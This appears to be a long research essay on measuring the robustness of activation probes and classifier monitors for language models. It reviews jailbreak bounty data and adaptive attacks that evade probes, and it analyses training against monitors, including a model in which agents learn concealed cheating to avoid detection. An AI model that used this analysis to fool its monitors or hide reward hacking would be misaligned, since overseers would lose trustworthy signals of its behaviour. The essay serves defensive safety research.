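The most informative measure is probably attack compute, the computation an attacker needs to get past a monitor at a stated success rate. Nobody appears to have published that measurement for an activation monitor that guards a public product. Companies and government evaluators have instead counted queries, expert hours and dollars. Their figures show that some AI systems have become much harder to misuse since 2024, but not how much of the improvement came from monitors. The figures also include almost no evidence on whether monitors do better on larger models.

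### What counts as defeating a monitor

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes. An attack on a monitor has to achieve two things at once. The model must still do something harmful, and the monitor's score must stay at or below its threshold. Attack compute for a monitor is then

C(p) = the smallest C for which P[ harm(x′) = 1 and score(x′) ≤ t ] ≥ p

Here x′ is an input the attacker produced with computation C, harm(x′) is 1 if the model's response gives the attacker what they wanted, and t is the threshold. The stated share of attempts, p, might be 50%.

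An attack succeeds only if the same attempt gets past the monitor and draws a harmful answer from the model. Suppose 60% of altered requests get past a monitor, but the model gives a harmful answer to only 40% of those. The attack's success rate is 24%, although a test of the monitor alone would put it at 60%. Kramár and colleagues therefore used an automated grader to check whether the model's response to each rewritten request was harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high for detail as the answer from a model without safeguards.

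The measured success rate also depends on when a flag counts as blocking an attack. The Anthropic team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised a flag at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may understate the attack success rate, since an answer can be dangerous before it is finished.

Unlike the usual attack success rate, C(p) includes requests that the monitor misses without any attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded requests. If the model answered those requests, an attacker could reach a 5% success rate without attacking the monitor.

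The threshold also has to be tied to a false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything is impossible to evade. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe that missed only 3.9% of rewritten requests, by far the lowest share of any monitor in the study. But it also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about computer security, so it would be useless in practice.

Even a fixed false-positive rate depends on which harmless data the developer used to set it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a small recurrent network that reads the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The team set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. It then flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions from another source, but only 0.56% of ordinary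 coding sessions. Anthropic's team set a probe and several separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Two monitors with the same nominal rate can therefore disrupt harmless use to very different degrees, so it may not be fair to compare the compute needed to attack them.

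### Steps, FLOPs, queries or hours?

The result of comparing model sizes can depend on the unit of effort. For example, an attacker with full access might search for a 100-token wording that defeats monitors on two language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, both pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Each step of the search runs the model forwards and backwards over those 100 tokens, which takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token. A step therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOPs on the small model and 6 × 10^12 on the large one.

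Suppose the attacker reaches a 50% success rate after 2,000 steps on the small model and 500 on the large one.

| Unit | 1-billion model | 10-billion model | Harder to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 500 | Small |
| FLOPs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 | Large |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.000067% | 0.000017% | Small |

Defeating the monitor on the large model takes 2.5 times as many FLOPs as defeating the one on the smaller model, but only a quarter as many steps. Measuring the attack as a share of pretraining compute gives the same ranking as counting steps, because the attack and pretraining both take about six FLOPs per parameter per token. The number of parameters therefore cancels out, leaving only the attacker's steps and the numbers of tokens.

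FLOPs measure the total compute an attack uses, which can also be expressed as a cost in money. The number of attack steps measures how hard it is to change the monitor's decision, without counting the extra compute needed to run a larger model. The share of pretraining compute, which Howe and colleagues used, measures whether attacking a model still takes little compute compared with building it. Anyone who claims that larger models have more robust monitors should show that attacks need more steps as well as more FLOPs, to rule out the possibility that FLOPs rose only because larger models take more compute to run, an effect Howe and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5.

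The probe adds almost nothing to the compute an attacker needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 FLOPs per token. By the same kind of estimate, the model itself takes about 54 billion. If the monitor is instead a separate language model with 4 billion parameters, an attacker who wants to run the whole system would need about 8 billion additional FLOPs per token.

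Outside users can't run the model themselves, so the natural unit of effort for them is the query. Queries are easy to count, and the company can see and limit them. But a carefully planned prompt and a trivial variation on the previous one each count as one query. Hours of expert work include the planning, but the number of hours depends heavily on who does the work and what they already know.

Queries and hours also combine the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. A universal jailbreak works on most or all requests of some kind, so its finder only has to search once. If the search takes seven hours and the attacker then makes 1,000 harmful requests, the search time averages about 25 seconds per request. Someone who copies the attack from a website doesn't have to search for an attack at all.

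### Two monitors with the same failure rate

A single success rate, even at a stated amount of compute, can hide a large difference between monitors. Suppose monitors A and B both fail on 10% of attempts when the attacker uses 10^15 FLOPs. With each tenfold increase in compute, the log-odds of failure rise by 1.5 for A and by 1.0 for B. (These are natural logarithms. In the formula that Howe and colleagues fitted, *a* would be 0.65 for A and 0.43 for B.)

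A failure rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and ln(1/9) is about −2.2. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are zero. The attacker therefore has to raise the log-odds by 2.2, which takes 2.2/1.5, or about 1.46, tenfold increases in compute for A and 2.2 for B:

A: 10^15 × 10^1.46 ≈ 3 × 10^16 FLOPs

B: 10^15 × 10^2.2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 FLOPs

The same calculation works for other success rates.

| Attack success rate | Compute to defeat A | Compute to defeat B |
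|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^13 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 90% | 8.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^19 |

B takes more than five times as much compute as A to defeat half the time, and almost 30 times as much to defeat nine times out of ten. But an attacker who needs only a 2% success rate can reach it with about a quarter as much compute against B as against A. A developer who tested both monitors only at 10^15 FLOPs would see no difference.

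If attempts were independent, an attacker who used 2.0 × 10^13 FLOPs per attempt on B would need 50 attempts on average to succeed once, or about 10^15 FLOPs in total. An attacker who used enough compute to succeed half the time would need two attempts on average, but about 300 times as much compute in total. The attacker who used less compute would set off the alarm 49 times on average before the first success, so that strategy would be much less attractive if the company closed accounts after a few alarms.

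Real attempts are also far from independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request has a small chance of getting through, or that 2% of requests nearly always get through and the rest never do. Retrying a request helps only in the first case. A test should therefore report how many different requests succeeded at least once, as well as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

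Measuring such curves takes many attempts. If 10 out of 100 attempts succeed at 10^15 FLOPs, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 5.5% to 17%. Even if A's slope were known exactly, that interval would put its 50% point anywhere from 1.1 × 10^16 to 7.9 × 10^16 FLOPs. The slope also has to be measured precisely, because A and B differ only in their slopes. A researcher who measured a slope of 1.25 ± 0.25 couldn't tell which of the two they had.

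### Why the measured cost is only an upper bound

A test includes only the attacks that someone thought of trying. The measured attack compute is the least compute that any of them needs to reach the stated success rate. Adding another attack can only lower this minimum or leave it unchanged. The true minimum is therefore at most the measured one, apart from sampling error and provided that the successes were real.

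The measured effort can depend heavily on which attacker is used. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same 100 harmful objectives, with Beam's own defences in place but without the probe. The newer attacker needed 30 queries per objective to succeed on half of them, while the older one needed 131. With 256 queries, the newer one succeeded on 84% and the older one on 54%. A team with only the older attacker would have overestimated the number of queries needed by more than a factor of four, and even 30 is only the lowest figure so far. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier estimates of the effort needed to defeat those systems may therefore be too high.

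Establishing the minimum effort needed to defeat a monitor would require a proof that covers every possible attack. A linear probe's margin gives roughly this kind of bound for attackers who edit activations directly, but nobody has a comparable result for users who reword their requests.

The gap between the measured effort and the true minimum could also create a false trend across model sizes. Suppose the most efficient possible attack takes 10^15 FLOPs on both a small and a large model. Researchers develop their own attack on small models, and it takes 2 × 10^15 FLOPs on the small model and 2 × 10^16 on the large one. They would conclude that the monitor on the large model was ten times as robust, but the difference would come only from their attack working less well there. Running several attacks, and tuning each equally on every model, would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

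### Serious failures per thousand queries

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) has the most detailed published test of a production system that includes a probe. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that would get one of its Claude models to answer eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious failure of the safeguards if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

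The team tested four systems in this way. The first, from the previous generation, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second used a single classifier that judged the response in the context of the prompt. In the third, a small classifier screened everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final system used a linear probe for the screening, which passed on roughly 5.5% of traffic. The system then combined the probe's score for that traffic with a separate classifier's score, weighting the two almost equally.

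The table's last column gives 95% intervals calculated from the team's counts, assuming that serious failures follow a Poisson distribution, as independent rare events do.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
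| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first system and the last, but the intervals mostly overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more useful. The last system received 22% of the queries that testers sent to these two systems. If both were equally robust, we would expect about three of the 14 failures to occur on the last system, and the chance of one or none would be about 15%.

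The final system may well be stronger, but one failure isn't enough to show it. If testers had sent it as many queries as they sent the first system and found three failures, the corresponding chance would have been only about 1%. These calculations also slightly overstate the certainty, because the attempts weren't independent. A single skilled tester can send thousands of queries and find several related weaknesses.

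We also can't tell from the hours whether the final system was harder to defeat. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, which works out at more than 100 queries an hour. The person who found its one serious failure reported taking 30 hours, which the team notes was the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. But the final system has only one such time, while the first has 13, and the shortest of 13 times is usually well below their average. The first system would therefore probably have had a shorter minimum even if it had been just as hard to defeat. On the third system, serious failures took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one on the final system.

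The results for fully universal jailbreaks are somewhat more encouraging. Four strategies got all eight answers from the first system with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours. One did so on the second system, after 100 hours, and none did on the last two. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. So the lack of successes in the programme wasn't good evidence that none were possible.

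Several things also changed between the first and last tests. The model behind the classifiers went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic built the separate classifier on a newer model. The team replaced four of the eight questions. They gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, which probably made attacking easier. They also raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for narrower ones, which may have given testers less reason to report attacks that barely counted as serious.

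When comparing the first two systems, the team argued that a change in the underlying model mattered little because the classifiers mostly determined robustness. That is reasonable for separate classifiers but doesn't apply to a probe, because a new model has new activations and needs a new probe.

The results therefore apply to the system as a whole, so an attacker's failure to get past it can't be attributed to the probe alone. The system was at least not obviously weaker than its predecessors, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and used about 3.5% as much compute as the first system.

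### Recorded attacks and attackers who adapt

Probes used alone appear to perform very well on attacks that testers collected beforehand. Anthropic's best probe, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of attacks at the 0.1% refusal rate. It was nearly as good as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and added almost no computation. Probes that read fewer layers missed more. But this was a static test, so it shows only how well the probe recognises familiar kinds of attack.

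The Iris Cyber Probe had a similar result in November 2026. Alfano and colleagues took successful attacks on Beam that an automated attacker had found and checked which ones the probe would have flagged by the end of the harmful response. The attacker's success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They note that the attacker received no feedback from the probe, so the test measures how many recorded attacks the probe intercepts, not how well it would detect attacks by someone trying to avoid it.

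The probe looks less effective when the same data are counted by objective. Without monitoring, the attacker succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful objectives. The probe caught about 93% of the recorded successful attacks, but it caught every one for only 61 of the 77 objectives, or 79%. The 79% figure is more relevant for a patient attacker with one particular objective, and it would probably be lower if the attacker got feedback from the probe.

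Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on requests altered with published jailbreaks and on harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. The table also shows how often the monitors flagged harmless conversations about computer security that resembled attacks. The last two rows are for language models instructed to classify the request.

| Monitor | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
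|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Selected attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Same probe with a different scoring rule | 3.6% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed by an AI system | 11.3% | 27.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 13.1% |

Replacing the linear probe with the selected one nearly eliminated misses on published jailbreaks, but reduced misses on rewritten requests by only about five percentage points. A developer who had tested only published jailbreaks would have thought the problem was almost solved. Every monitor in the table missed at least a fifth of the rewritten requests. The more capable of the two Gemini classifiers did no better on them, but it also raised fewer false alarms, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they flag requests.

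Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests adaptive, but the final version of their attack used only one rewriting of each request. The test therefore was not fully adaptive, and it doesn't show how the miss rate rises with the attacker's effort. An earlier version, in which the attacker received feedback and tried again, was no more successful. The team writes that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cites other researchers who argue that a significant reduction may be impossible.

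That statement is stronger evidence than the low miss rates on recorded attacks, because the people who built the probes had every reason to look for an improvement. It doesn't measure attack compute, though, and a monitor that an adaptive attacker always defeats eventually can still be worth having if defeating it takes a hundred times as long.

### Expert hours and dollars

Government evaluators have the best record of how much effort jailbreaks take across successive systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to several layers of defence, including monitors and better training of the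 models.

Part of the difference may arise because the expert found and exploited a publicly known weakness in the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. Ten minutes is therefore closer to the time needed to look up a weakness than to the time needed to discover one, although an actual attacker could have looked it up just as easily.

The effort varies almost as much within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, put the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The developers had focused most of their defensive work on biology. A figure for one kind of harm therefore shouldn't be used as a measure of the whole model.

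This makes it hard to extend the series beyond 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This doesn't show a decline from the earlier seven hours, because that test covered biology, where safeguards have generally been stronger. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute couldn't verify how strong the final version was.

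FAR.AI, a research organisation, has started to estimate the cost of attacks in dollars, so attacks that need a lot of computing can be compared with those that need a lot of skilled work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four leading models, tested under the same conditions for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

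That last figure shows only that the attacks FAR.AI ran don't work within that budget, which is still useful to know if most real attackers have similar tools. It is neither an upper bound on the true cost, because the attacks never succeeded, nor a lower bound, because someone else might have an attack that costs $1,000.

Companies can run much larger searches. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100 chip, in an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an A100's peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, that is at most about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs. If the company published how many jailbreaks the search had found after each tenfold increase in compute, outsiders could draw a curve like those for monitors A and B. The total alone doesn't show how much compute a successful attack takes.

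None of these series isolates the effect of model size. The UK AI Security Institute came closest by comparing models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

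Figures from commercial systems can mislead anyone who plots the compute needed to defeat a monitor against model size. Companies tend to put their best safeguards on their most capable models, so the curve could rise even if size itself had no effect. They also change the probe, its training data and the other defences between releases. Isolating the effect of size would require a controlled model family like the one described earlier, with the false-positive rate fixed on the same harmless traffic and attackers given as much time to adapt to the largest model as to the smallest.

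## What changes when the monitored model is trained against the monitor?

Results from image classifiers are a poor guide here, because attacking a classifier leaves the network that computes the features fixed, while training a model against its own monitor changes it. Experiments on reward models, which developers use to train language models, are a closer precedent. They suggest that a larger model won't necessarily defeat a fixed monitor sooner, and that a larger monitor takes longer to defeat. But a reward model scores only the text the trained model writes, while a probe depends on that model's activations, so a probe is probably easier to defeat.

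### Pressure on the weights

Someone attacking an image classifier can't change its weights, whereas training against a monitor changes the monitored model's weights directly. One update affects how the model processes every later input, and there is no equivalent of the 8/255 per-pixel limit on changes to an image.

Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. But the penalty doesn't directly limit changes to the activations. For example, the rotation of the residual stream described in the introduction would defeat the old probe while keeping the KL divergence at zero.

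Scale also favours the monitored model instead of the monitor, because enlarging the model adds few weights to the monitor. Wu and Wei's last-token probe has about one weight for every two million in the 7-billion-parameter model it monitors, and doubling that model's width and depth would make that about one for every eight million. This ratio doesn't measure how vulnerable the probe is, but it does mean that the usual reason for expecting size to help the defender no longer applies.

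### Penalties, selection and drift

The most direct pressure comes from putting the monitor's score into the training objective:

maximise E[ r − λs ] − μ·KL

Here r is the task reward, s is the monitor's score, λ is the size of the penalty and μ is how strongly KL divergence is restrained. Using a probe this way costs little. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training reward came from a frozen probe that judged whether answers met set criteria. The probe's 3,766 labels cost about $2.43.

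The effect of training against a probe depends a lot on whether the developer keeps updating it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models learned to satisfy frozen probes without behaving much better, but that their behaviour did improve when the probes were continually refitted. With refitted probes, a 14-billion-parameter model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

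Training moved the features but didn't remove them. New linear probes fitted after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy. Those AUROCs come from examples like the ones the probes were fitted on, so they don't show how accurate the new probes would remain under further training.

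Some developers deliberately avoid training models against their monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reports that OpenAI leaves the training rewards of flagged samples unchanged, because penalising them might encourage the model to hide its misalignment.

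A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to choose among finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this is fundamentally different from training against the monitor. If the developer draws models until one passes, the chance that it behaves well is the share of passing models that do. Suppose half of all candidates behave well, and the monitor passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, of the models that pass behave well. Training against the monitor doesn't guarantee this share, because it can produce badly behaved models that pass far more than 30% of the time.

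The guarantee is of little use if good candidates are rare. With the same monitor, if 1% of candidates behave well, only about 3% of those that pass do.

Selection also applies limited pressure. Choosing the highest-scoring of n independent candidates shifts the distribution they come from by a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Hochberg mentions that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 gives a divergence of about 2.3, and the best of 1,000 about 5.9. But if each round of candidates starts from the last winner, the pressure accumulates and selection becomes a slow form of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that what developers keep out of training determines how well they can measure alignment.

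A probe can also go out of date without anyone optimising against it. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by two standard deviations along a probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. If ordinary fine-tuning rotates that difference by 60 degrees, and the spread is the same in every direction, only half of the difference remains along the old direction. The AUROC falls to about 0.76, though refitting the probe would restore it to 0.92. Hochberg notes that one large set of experiments found such changes with or without a probe penalty. This drift should usually do less damage than training against the probe, just as random changes to an activation do less damage than worst-case ones.

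### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model is a language model that scores answers by how much people would like them, and developers train other models to score well on it. Because the scores are an imperfect substitute for people's judgement, too much training can raise them while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

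They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, while best-of-n leaves them alone, samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With D for the square root of KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = D(α − βD)

reinforcement learning: R = D(α − β ln D)

The constants α and β differ between the two. α describes how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

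Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, but β fell steadily as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at D = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βD. With α set to 1 for illustration, small changes in β make a big difference:

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 0.33 | 54.6 | 2.46 |

Cutting β by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40, lets training go almost three times as far before the gold score starts to fall.

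Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of trained model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although they had thought the larger model might over-optimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The results were similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

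If monitors followed this pattern, a probe of fixed size would withstand about as much training against it whether the monitored model was large or small, and a larger monitor would withstand more. But it's unclear what counts as a larger probe. The proxies were whole language models with a small scoring layer on top, so enlarging one improved the features as well as the layer. A probe on a larger monitored model also gets features from a larger network, but training against the probe can change that network.

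A developer could restore the separation between the monitor and the model in training by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and putting the probe on the copy. This setup is much closer to a reward model, so the 2022 results would be some reason for optimism if the copy grew along with the monitored model. They are weaker evidence about a probe on the model in training, because that model can change its activations without changing its text.

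The 2022 study also helps to explain why refitting works. If a developer divides training into k stretches that each cover an equal share of D, and refits the proxy between them, the final gold score rises by βD ln k, as long as α and β stay the same. In the table's first row, refitting once at the halfway point would add 0.94 to the score of 1.36. This is only loosely comparable to refitting probes, because Gao and colleagues had fresh human labels in mind, while the probes were refitted on new activations from the same labelled examples.

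Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models could not do. Today's models are far more capable, so the warning matters much more now.

### Later results on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. In these methods, the same network acts as both the trained model and the reward model, so the finding can't be used to predict how a fixed probe would hold up. But it suggests that a monitor that grows with the model might depend less on shallow patterns.

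The number of labels may matter more than either size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it fitted well for all of them. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm.

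For a probe with 3,766 labels, ln M is about 8.2. With a hundred times as many labels, ln M would rise only to 12.8, and the achievable gain would grow by about a quarter. The trained model's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a fixed probe would support the same amount of training on any model. A larger monitor would raise the limit only if it also had more labels. These estimates are rough because the theory concerns comparisons between answers, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model.

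In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did vary the size of the trained model. They trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the stories. Larger training judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This result again favours increasing the size of the monitor.

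The forecast for a fixed monitor is less clear. When a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only a verdict, larger writers did better throughout the range. When the judge reasoned first, the two smallest writers were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, but the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer around step 130. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the team doesn't claim to have shown this. These results don't flatly contradict the 2022 result, which compared KL divergence instead of steps.

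Reasoning judges were also more accurate on a fixed test set, but the writers trained with them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A probe's AUROC may be a similarly poor predictor of how well the probe holds up in training. However, the rating judge came from the same model family as the others, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. That judge picked the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 pairs.

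An experiment with an actual probe also suggests that the monitor's quality matters. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector produced either honest models or undetected deception, depending on the detector's accuracy, the strength of KL regularization and how much the model could explore. Their detector used the original model's activations, so it was more like a reward model than a probe on the model being trained.

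### Can a penalty select for concealment?

Over-optimisation curves describe how far training can go, but not which behaviour replaces the one that a developer penalises. Hochberg treats a penalty as a form of natural selection. In his mathematical model, an AI agent faces tasks, some of them unsolvable, and can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task can't be solved. Success earns 1, and so does undetected cheating. Honest work on a solvable task costs e, cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. If the developer withholds the reward from detected cheating, the average payoffs are

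open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − k − c

Suppose d_O is 0.9, d_K is 0.3, k and c are both 0.05, and e is 0.2. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.6. Honest work on a solvable task yields 0.8, so the penalty deters cheating there. On a task the agent knows it can't solve, honest work yields nothing, so the agent does best by cheating and concealing it. The monitor would then flag a third as many episodes on those tasks as it did when the agent cheated openly, though the agent cheated just as often. To deter concealed cheating on those tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. An agent that isn't sure whether it can solve a task would choose concealed cheating if it put the chance that the task was unsolvable above 25%.

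A penalty on top of the lost reward can change this. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a penalty of a little over twice the reward would make concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks earn less than giving up. In Hochberg's example, the penalty has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

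Hochberg assumes that costs and detection rates stay constant during training, and that the agent already tries concealed cheating occasionally. A constant d_K is a generous assumption for a probe whose features can keep changing. He also assumes that the agent learns separately for each confidence level, but relaxes this in simulations.

Model size isn't a variable in his equations, and increasing it could strengthen or weaken the incentive to cheat. A more capable agent can solve more tasks honestly, which leaves fewer on which cheating would increase its reward. But it may also conceal cheating more easily or be harder to catch. If easier concealment lowered c from 0.05 to 0.01 in the example, the monitor would need to catch 94% of concealed cheating instead of 90%.

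Hochberg's reanalysis of published training runs gives little support to the idea that stronger penalties cause more concealment. The runs trained coding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, using penalties from deception probes. He compared how often their programs passed a visible test with how often they passed all the tests. The two rates differed by more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, and in 46 of 86, 31 of 90 and 13 of 90 runs at penalties of 1, 3 and 10. The results fit the idea that a large enough penalty can work, though they don't test his equations.

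Low probe scores were a poor sign of good behaviour. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 had a low score on the trained model's own activations, and 75 of those had a gap above 10 points. Checking the same text on a frozen copy of the original model ruled out 52 of the 119, including 42 with such a gap, but 33 of the remaining 67 also had one. A frozen copy helps, but the developer still has to test behaviour directly.

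Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the faulty test, because the agent then gains nothing from concealment. Rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task can't be solved can also help. He also recommends a second monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing among models. If concealed cheating occurs in 10% of episodes, and the second monitor catches 80% of it while the training monitor catches 30%, their flag rates will differ by five percentage points. But the rates would match if whatever fooled the training monitor also fooled the second one.

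### Three models are not a trend

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) compared model sizes directly. They found that the outcome was qualitatively the same in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and depended more on the monitor's design than on model size.

The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so each larger model also came from a new generation or a different developer and had different training data. If size made monitors easier to defeat and newer training data made them harder to defeat, the two effects could cancel and produce similar results for all three models. A clear rise or fall in robustness could also have come from the data alone.

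The models also span only one doubling in size. Fitting a straight line to three points leaves only one spare observation for estimating the scatter between models. For these sizes, the fitted change per doubling would have to be about 17 times the estimated scatter to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison is reasonable evidence against a dramatic change between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but it can't rule out a gradual trend that would matter over a hundredfold increase in size.

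## What else separates a monitor from an ordinary classifier?

Unlike someone attacking an image classifier, someone evading a monitor also needs a useful answer from the model. This makes the attack harder, though apparently less so on more capable models. But long prompts and ordinary typing errors can make a monitor fail even without an attacker. Developers can also keep a monitor secret, ban users who repeatedly trigger it, or combine it with another monitor, and image benchmarks don't account for any of these defenses.

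### The attacker also needs a useful answer

Rewriting a request to get past a monitor can make it harder for the model to answer well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure the loss as

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports, for example, that two attacks of kinds that had beaten Anthropic's previous classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Those are losses of 56% and 34% by the formula, which understates the damage because the test offers four choices per question and guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

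Attackers can look for a jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy less. Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then jailbreaking them. Across eight jailbreaks, the loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear link to how often a jailbreak got the model to answer.

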